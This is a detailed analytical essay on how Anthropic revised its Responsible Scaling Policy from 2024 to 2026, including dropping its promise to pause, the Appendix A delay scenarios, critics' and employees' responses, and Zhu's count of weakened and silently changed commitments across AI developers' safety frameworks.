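Anthropic's announcement adds three practical reasons, one of which is that its tests have not produced clear answers. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and competitors. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. By the time laboratory trials finish, more powerful models are available. If Anthropic paused, it would be asking others to follow on evidence that it finds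 ambiguous itself.

Another reason is that Anthropic found governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little traction at the US federal level. The last reason is that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more dangerous models on its own. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Rejecting that option was the honest choice, since outsiders would have found it harder to recognise a weak standard with a strict name.

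Anthropic's example of an impossible safeguard is less convincing. It cites RAND's statement that SL5, RAND's standard for stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, is "currently not possible". But GovAI equates the old ASL-4 Security Standard with SL4, a lower level, and version 3.0 itself recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate AI research. RAND's statement does not show that SL4 was out of reach. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, did address the lower level. In his informed but personal judgement, there was no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing or slowing down to a similar degree. The company's leaders thought models might well need that protection within that period.

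### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 contains a few commitments that do not depend on competitors. The main one is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections already in place. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

Anthropic publishes its goals for later safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, misuse protections and public policy. One goal is to propose a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic grades its progress in public but says the goals are not hard commitments. It will try not to make a goal easier merely because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky argued that people work harder towards ambitious goals they can achieve than towards ones they consider hopeless. He thought the old policy had been effective mostly because staff knew that its goals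 were public and had the leadership's support, so anything that endangered them met resistance. He expected the embarrassment of missing a public goal to remain a strong incentive, though weaker than the prospect of having to stop training. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether the Roadmap would be as effective.

The rewrite also changed the rules for proceeding despite a serious danger. Anthropic may now argue that its own models add relatively little to a risk that other developers' models impose anyway. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a stronger internal check than in the 2.x versions, under which the two officers could approve a deployment without either body's consent.

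If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies on that argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The last duty is weaker than the one it replaced, because the old exception required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case to the government, and now it only has to report what it did.

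### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the remaining duties to delay. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models past the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic is in the lead if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. For example, if the lead is six months and the safeguards take a year, Anthropic can resume after six months, before the safeguards are finished.

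**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This case applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can judge, it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction. The duty does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless about safety.

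In the **general upleveling** scenario, a competitor adopts a measure that reduces one of the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the result, but it need not delay anything. The scenario is not limited to highly capable models. GovAI welcomes this commitment as a way to make companies compete on safety and encourages others to copy it.

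The gaps are easier to see in particular cases.

| Case | Does Appendix A require a delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is far ahead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are weaker | Yes, until it catches up |
| Two rivals are close behind, one careful and one careless | No |
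| A model can help experts design new biological weapons but is not highly capable | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell how capable or careful its rivals are | It must use its best judgement |

The third case may be the most likely in a close race, and Anthropic designed the rewrite for it. The fourth has less justification, because Anthropic's argument about competition does not explain why a large lead should oblige it to hold back a model that automates research but not one that helps to make a weapon worse than any past pandemic. In that case Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, which may or may not be enough. The first two cases depend on the threshold for AI research, so when Anthropic raised that threshold in July 2026, it also postponed its duty to delay.

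The last case reverses the earlier versions' burden of proof. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as dangerous. Under Appendix A, it needs clear or strong evidence about other companies before it must delay, and competitors have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this evidence. Karnofsky described these commitments as a way to signal intentions and thought that, as written, they would do little good or harm. He did not want Anthropic to promise a costly pause whenever it lacked proof that its rivals were being careful.

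### GovAI's case for honesty

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote the GovAI analysis, which gives their own views rather than the organisation's. They first reacted rather negatively but became more positive as they studied the details. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could retain the promise and actually pause, which in its own view would leave it unable to do safety research. It could retain the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment nobody will follow.

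The argument is sound if Anthropic was never going to pause, which Williams and Freund already thought likely. But the temptation they describe remains under the new policy, since Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little risk, though it must now make that argument in public and win the approval of two more bodies. Anthropic also had options between promising a full pause and promising none. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the Board to approve any deployment above a certain level of capability.

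They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because the pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. An actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have persuaded governments to act. They do not expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model. They argue that if the underlying problem is that companies cannot restrain themselves alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

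Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the analysts' greatest worry about other companies is that some may cite the rewrite as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary policy would not make any frontier company pause for long, so little is lost if they admit it. He may be right about what companies would do, but a written promise gives employees and the public something to cite when a company breaks it.

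The law may limit how far other companies can follow Anthropic in removing the promise to pause. A LessWrong commenter pointed out to Karnofsky that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows companies to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. That requirement resembles the promise Anthropic removed, though each company still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

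Some outsiders were more favourable to Anthropic than GovAI was. Mowshowitz quotes davidad, an AI safety researcher, who thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement. He no longer considered such an agreement plausible, so he concluded that racing was now the right choice, for safety as well as profit.

### The charge of broken trust

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would, and he says almost none of the critics think it should. He argues that a company that makes a promise, benefits from it and then withdraws it has to accept the consequences, even if withdrawing it is right. Besides the damage to trust and coordination, he expects the change to encourage people who want to go ahead whatever the danger. He wants Anthropic to stop calling its plans commitments and to say it "intends" to follow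 them.

He also compares the new rule with the old exception, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small. Now, he writes, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first, even when the added risk is not small. This is correct for a close race and for the weapons thresholds, but he leaves out that Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model when the company has a clear lead.

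Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all competitors were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz takes this as a promise to be only as responsible as the least responsible major rival. The standard in the second scenario is higher than that, because the duty applies only when every relevant rival has strong safeguards. But this also means that one careless rival is enough to remove the duty, which is a more serious weakness than the one Mowshowitz describes.

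Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong commenter who had disputed Anthropic's security claims in 2025, gave the most direct evidence that people took the pause to be binding. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some of them also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had these conversations while asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward.

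Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but did not think the RSP was a good reason to do so. He argued that a company that stopped because of an ill-judged promise would look as if it wanted to hold back its competitors after dropping out of the race itself.

His account of private conversations would be weak evidence on its own, but there is a public example. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it continue. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had said only that the policy stated where the lines were, not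 that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair description of the literal exchange. But the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually stop, and the quoted sentence did not settle that because the company could withdraw it before it applied.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context but accepted their larger point. He wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this was poor judgement, his own included, and deserved criticism. He also agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Because he was speaking against his employer's interest, his admission is the best available evidence that the misunderstanding was not simply the critics' fault.

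Thomas added that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff as far back as January 2025, which makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The internal discussion did not amount to a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the Board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But for about a year, outsiders reading the promise did not know that people inside the company were considering whether to drop it.

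### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered the critics in a post that he presented as his own view. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and METR's first description of such policies suggested an escape clause of this kind. He had hoped the policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and would prepare the way for regulation. A voluntary pause by one company, he wrote, had never been a central aim. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

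The reply is accurate about the text, at least from version 2.0 on, but it only partly answers Habryka, who did not deny that Anthropic could change its policy. He complained that employees had told him the company might revise the RSP as it learned what worked, but not that the whole commitment depended on competitors making the same one. He exempted Karnofsky because Karnofsky had described the policy to him consistently over the years.

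Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company had declared that a model had reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to stop or slow down for a long time, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any. Honest reporting of high risks may be worth more than a promise to pause that discourages the company from finding them.

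Anthropic's own staff also took the promise seriously, since it could distort their judgement only if they expected it to bind them. Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, because the rewrite had taken him about a year of effort. Kaplan told TIME that he did not think the company was making "any kind of U-turn", but Karnofsky was more candid and described the move away from implied promises to pause as the biggest change in the new version.

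He thought a pause might become the right choice and had written privately about the circumstances that would justify one, but he did not trust himself to define them well enough for a binding rule. He expected that a company that stopped alone under current conditions would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He also thought a company that was winning the race could propose a halt more credibly than one that had dropped out.

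Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without the old policy's fixed thresholds, the risk might rise gradually and never cause alarm. Under that policy, a model reaching a threshold could stop development and draw attention to the danger.

### Version 3.1 and the summer of 2026

Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it may pause even where the policy does not require it. The amendment took effect on 2 April 2026, the day after Mowshowitz published his essay, though nothing indicates that it was a response to him. It corrects a possible misreading of Appendix A as a complete list of the situations in which Anthropic would pause. But Anthropic was already free to pause voluntarily, so the amendment adds no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

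That summer Anthropic did stop some of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post published on 31 August 2026, it wrote that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations.

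The pauses are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never slow down once freed from its promise. They also fit Karnofsky's view that Anthropic can respond to a danger without a rule written years earlier. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to suspend particular training environments, so the company was using the discretion it had kept.

The summer's pauses are much weaker evidence about the promise Anthropic gave up, which was to stop building more capable models altogether until the safeguards were ready, even if competitors continued. Suspending part of the training for a few weeks does not test whether Anthropic would do that. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" in a way that significantly set it back. By that standard, the pauses were probably too short and too limited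 to settle the matter.

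## What the changes have in common, counted commitment by commitment

Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in both rewrites. It left the first change out of its changelog and explained the second at length. Outside readers have argued over about ten such changes, but each rewrite altered several times as many commitments, and most of those changes have attracted little public comment. Zhu tried to count them all in *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 preprint that Zhu later corrected. By Zhu's counts, Anthropic loosened far more of its existing commitments than it tightened in both rewrites. The counts are less reliable as a measure of how openly it did so.

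### How Zhu counts a change

Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and any explanations they had published for their revisions. Seven had at least two versions to compare. Zhu then traced twelve revisions sentence by sentence, including Anthropic's two rewrites.

Each commitment is counted separately. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we will test", "we aim to test" and "we may test" all count. "We test" is as strong as "we will test", because the present tense in a policy describes a standing practice. Definitions, descriptions of the danger and reports of past tests do not count.

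Zhu takes each commitment in the older text and looks for the passage in the newer one that covers the same subject. Zhu then codes the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu codes a commitment with no predecessor as added, and one that tightens in one respect but loosens in another as weakened.

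A material change has to affect at least one of six things, and rewording alone does not count. The examples below come from Anthropic's revisions and are not Zhu's own codings.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2.2 excludes more insiders from the security standard |
| Threshold or trigger | Version 2.0 extends the testing interval from three months to six |
| Responsible actor | Staff choose the capability tests, which the Board used to approve |
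| Strength | Anthropic "aims to have met" a security standard that it once had to meet |
| Disclosure | Version 3.4 limits guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees |
| Consequence | Interim measures can take the place of a pause |

Some of the rules depend on small differences in wording. Changing "will" to "aim to" counts as material, but changing "must" to "will" does not. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as defining what the commitment covers, so shortening it is material. Shortening a list that begins with "for example" is not.

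Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account identifies the commitment, or a recognisable group that includes it, but not what happened to it, the change is partly announced. Otherwise, it is silent. Microsoft, for example, reduced its internal discussions about improving its framework from every six months to every twelve, and this was partly announced because its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". Posts by employees in a personal capacity do not count, so Karnofsky's long explanation of version 3.0 could not improve Anthropic's result.

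This gives two rates of silent change. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### The two rewrites

Zhu found 79 material changes to commitments between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Anthropic announced 35 of them, left 12 unmentioned and partly announced 32, so that a reader of its account could have known of the change but not exactly what it was. The strict rate counts both partly announced and unmentioned changes, which gives (32 + 12) / 79, or 0.56. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned ones, which gives 12 / 79, or 0.15.

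The second rewrite, from version 2.2 to 3.0, made 86 material changes. Its rates were higher, at 0.67 strict and 0.31 lenient. Anthropic announced 28 of the changes, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27.

The next table separates the changes by direction. The first column includes removed and relocated commitments. The numbers of announced changes are calculated from the rates and totals Zhu published.

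| | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0, all material changes | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Fully announced | 26 (55%) | 4 (40%) | 5 (23%) |
| 2.2 to 3.0, all material changes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Fully announced | 13 (23%) | 1 (25%) | 14 (54%) |

Among commitments that already existed, weakenings outnumbered strengthenings by almost five to one in the 2024 rewrite and by fourteen to one in the 2026 rewrite. If new commitments were included and all counted as strengthenings, weakenings would still make up 59 per cent of the changes in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2026. Those percentages probably understate the share of weakenings, because even a new sentence saying only that the company "may" do something would count as a strengthening.

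Other developers show a similar tendency. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened them. Without Anthropic's two rewrites, the share is still 67 per cent.

Companies fully announced 48 per cent of strengthenings but only 30 per cent of weakenings in the eight revisions for which they published an account. Anthropic's first rewrite, in 2024, is the only one of the eight in which the developer announced a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings. This counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but the rewrite had only ten strengthenings, and the order would have reversed if Zhu had judged two cases differently.

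The change between the two rewrites is based on larger counts. In 2024 Anthropic fully announced more than half of its weakenings and less than a quarter of its additions. In 2026 those proportions were almost exactly reversed. Anthropic's page of versions also emphasizes additions. Anthropic introduces version 3.0 there by naming two of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmaps and the Risk Reports, and refers readers elsewhere for the reasoning. Its March 2025 entry also presented a new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced.

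The form of the two accounts may explain some of this. For version 2.0 Anthropic published about 4,700 words that included eleven list items. For version 3.0 it published about 14,300 words, mostly continuous argument, with only three. A company arguing for a new approach will naturally write mostly about the large decisions, and Anthropic did explain the end of the old pause very fully. But a short list would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to know what had happened to a smaller promise. Across the eight revisions, lists tended to be more complete than essays, but randomly reassigning the list and essay labels produces a difference at least as large about 13 per cent of the time, so Zhu cannot establish that this is true in general.

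### Changelogs and redlines as evidence

A redline shows readers what a developer left out. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the two rewrites, where readers most needed them.

Zhu traced version 3.1 separately to see how well a redline shows changes. Of 61 commitments, 56 were unchanged in substance, four were weaker, and one was new. The redline marks all five material changes, so the strict and lenient rates are both zero. For a reader with only the changelog and the version 3.1 entry on Anthropic's page, the strict rate would be two in five and the lenient rate one in five. In that entry, Anthropic wrote that it would log all further changes both on the page and in the changelog, but neither lists a change it was making that day to the rule for comparing internal models.

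The count of silent changes is zero partly by definition, because a redline shows every edit. But a redline does not distinguish an edit that matters from a corrected date. In version 3.1, the reader had to find five material changes among fifteen marked passages, six of which were editorial. For two of the five, Anthropic never stated whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. A careful reader therefore also needs a changelog, which gives the company's interpretation of the changes but may omit some of them.

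Either record is much less useful if the earlier text is unavailable. Since December 2025 Anthropic has also maintained a Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document explaining how it complies with the law. The framework's changelog lists four versions up to July 2026, but Zhu found that the first three texts were no longer on the portal that hosts it. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to "better align" them with its threat models. Without the earlier texts, outsiders can no longer check whether that revision made the tiers stricter.

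Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) added another kind of record, a list of changes to the policy since the previous report. Its five headings include the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, the dates a report covers, redactions, and the review of Risk Reports. The list is convenient because it gathers several amendments in one place, but it arrives late. Anthropic had changed the review of Risk Reports in version 3.2, more than three months earlier.

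The law does not yet fill the gap. California requires a large developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed but doesn't necessarily list what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, for example, contains much more about why the policy changed than about what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work for a company that already knows what it has edited.

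### How far the counts can be trusted

Zhu is the study's only human author. A system built on Claude models produced the first set of codes for all 710 rows, each of which describes one commitment in one revision. Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually, then accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three further runs of the same procedure produced conflicting codes for 249 rows. Zhu re-examined all 249 and changed the announcement code in 125, mostly from silent to partly announced.

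The effect on Anthropic's figures was large.

| Revision | Edition of the study | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | First | 33 | 5 | 38 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Corrected | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | First | 23 | 12 | 51 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Corrected | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

According to the first edition, Anthropic gave no hint of half its changes in October 2024. The corrected figure is 15 per cent, although neither Anthropic's text nor its account of the revision had changed in the meantime. The strict rate barely moved, because most corrections shifted a change between two categories that rate treats alike. Weakenings far outnumbered strengthenings both before and after correction. The first rewrite had 42 weakenings and 12 strengthenings in the first edition, and 47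 and 10 after correction. The second rewrite had 57 weakenings and 3 strengthenings in the first edition, and 56 and 4 after correction.

The coding of whether a developer had announced a change was also weak in tests of agreement. Zhu had two newer Claude models independently code a sample of fifty rows and compared their answers with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Researchers who use this measure usually want about 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions.

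The two models agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.79. They may share reading habits that a person does not, in which case agreement among Claude models is weak evidence that a code is right. Anthropic also makes the models that helped judge its policy. There is no sign that this biased the result in either direction, but a second human coder would be more convincing than any number of additional runs. Zhu designed the coding rules and expected to find silent changes, yet most of the corrections favoured the developers.

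It can be hard to decide whether a change was announced. Version 2.2 contained a promise to delete a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them adequately, and version 3.0 does not. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention deletion but said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first counted this as a partial announcement and later as a full one. The later classification follows the study's rules, which accept a statement about a whole class of commitments. But someone who had relied on the promise would probably not have learned from that phrase that it had been removed.

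The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a changelog lists a section as changed and that section contains three altered promises, Zhu counts three partly announced changes where a reader might see one. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate across all developers fell from 0.64 to 0.49.

Every commitment also has the same weight in this count. The promise to pause counts once, and so does the promise to keep a list of capabilities that need further investigation, which Anthropic removed without comment in version 3.0. The ratio of 47 to 10 therefore doesn't measure how much weaker the policy became, because one important gain or loss could outweigh a dozen small changes in the other direction.

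Zhu did not trace versions 2.1 and 2.2, so the figures include neither the promise to define ASL-4 in advance nor the exclusion of insiders. Including the exclusion would have made Anthropic look slightly more open, because it would have counted as one weakening with a redline. The count would not have reflected how many employees the exclusion affected or that Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later.

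Finally, the study covers only AI developers' frameworks. Zhu acknowledges that it therefore cannot show whether a strict rate of about two-thirds is high compared with other regulated standards.

### What a single rating misses

Most assessments of these policies score one version at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 and the median was 18. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so Anthropic could have gained 20 points by adopting practices already in other companies' policies.

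Readers cannot tell from a score of 34 per cent whether last year's text would have earned 30 or 40. Suppose a policy receives ten points for a promise to pause and none for public risk reports. If the company then drops the promise and introduces reports worth ten points, the score stays the same, although people who depended on the pause have lost something that the reports do not replace. SaferAI's lower rating of version 2.0 in 2024 did show a change, but only because SaferAI had scored the old text by the same method a few weeks earlier.

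Stelling and colleagues found commitments that seemed to have weakened without clear justification, and wrote that outsiders cannot easily tell this from legitimate adaptation unless developers publish changelogs with reasons. They also suggested that companies state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. Readers could then measure each revision against that figure, which a changelog does not let them do. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on stating one. With such a figure, Anthropic could have shown in May 2025 that excluding insiders kept the risk within its limit, and Greenblatt could have challenged the calculation.

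Raters can still notice a prominent change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but recommends that the company reverse part of version 3.0. It also concludes that developers' frameworks in general have "weak teeth". This criticism is useful, but a rating of this kind offers no systematic way to find the smaller changes.

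Zhu's method has the opposite weakness, because it measures how a framework changes and ignores where it started. Cohere had no silent changes because it had published only one version of its framework, which scored lowest of the twelve. Anthropic promised more than its competitors and therefore had more to withdraw. The two kinds of study are compatible, since Anthropic's policy can be the most detailed in the industry and still have become looser with each rewrite.

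### The disputed changes side by side

The table compares the main changes that outsiders examined. The first four date from October 2024, the next two from March and May 2025, and the last four from 2026.

| Change | Direction | Disclosure | Timing | Anthropic's reason | What critics disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests replaced by a reasoned case (2.0) | Mixed; harder to check | Changelog | Seven months before Claude Opus 4 | Fixed tests misjudge risk and date quickly | The change |
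| Testing interval doubled (2.0) | Looser | Changelog, with old and new intervals | After tests finished three days late | Rushed tests are worse tests | Little; mostly the word "routinely" |
| Safeguards defined by results (2.0) | Mostly looser | Changelog; lost protection against states appears as a clarification | Seven months before Opus 4 | Flexibility | The change |
| Interim measures instead of a pause (2.0) | Mostly looser | Silent, according to Zhu | Seven months before Opus 4 | None found | The disclosure |
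| Promise to define ASL-4 early withdrawn (2.1) | Looser | Changelog, but not the web page | 52 days before Opus 4 | Dangers do not come in neat levels | Mostly the handling |
| Insiders excluded (2.2) | Looser | Changelog, web page and redline | Eight days before Opus 4 | Insider theft adds little to the dangers in question | The change, its timing and later its wording |
| Fourfold testing trigger dropped (3.0) | Looser | Partial, according to Zhu | Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | None for this trigger | The disclosure |
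| Lower AI research threshold dropped (3.0) | Looser | No redline; not in the web page entry | Two weeks after Anthropic called it hard to rule out | Heavy consequences discouraged honest findings | Little |
| General promise to pause dropped (3.0) | Looser | Explained at length | Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Pausing alone may increase the danger | Mostly the handling |
| AI research threshold revised (3.4) | Looser in some cases | Changelog and redline; reason incomplete | One week before 15 July, the date of the models in METR's next review | Steady progress is not runaway progress | Little |

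The table lists changes that somebody thought worth examining, so we can't infer from it that nearly every revision loosens the policy. Zhu's counts are a better guide to how often revisions loosen it because they include changes nobody complained about.

The same selection bias affects the columns on disclosure and criticism, because people can object only to what they have noticed. Anthropic published a redline and its reasons for the insider exclusion, and a detailed rebuttal appeared within nine days. The changelog omitted the 2024 change to the pause, and Zhu criticised the omission almost two years later. A developer that wanted to avoid criticism could wrongly conclude that it should disclose less, and anyone who judges companies by the number of complaints against them will tend to penalise the more open ones.

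Critics objected most strongly to the substance of a change when they thought Anthropic had underestimated a danger, as Greenblatt did with the theft of models that can do AI research. On the pause and ASL-4, they were more willing to concede that the old promise was imperfect or the change small, and they objected mainly to how Anthropic had made the promise and then withdrawn it. Better disclosure would have answered much of the complaint about ASL-4, but not the complaint about the insider exclusion, which was the best documented of the changes.

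Anthropic had recently struggled to follow several of the rules it loosened. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, and three of them concerned rules that version 2.0 changed: the testing interval, the replication tasks and the sixfold buffer. Revising a rule after trying to apply it is sensible, because a company can discover that way that the rule was badly designed. But a company might also revise a good rule because it was inconvenient, so the reasons have to be convincing in themselves. Anthropic's reasons are stronger for the buffer than for the interval.

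The timing column is most suggestive for the two 2025 amendments, since both came shortly before the first model they affected. The July 2026 amendment raises a similar question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. On 8 July, Anthropic had made its own threshold harder to reach in some cases. The wording of the threshold may therefore have mattered to a decision Anthropic was about to make, which gives outsiders a reason to examine that amendment as closely as Greenblatt examined the insider exclusion. METR's finding is not evidence of a motive, however, and a revision can be correct even when its timing is convenient.
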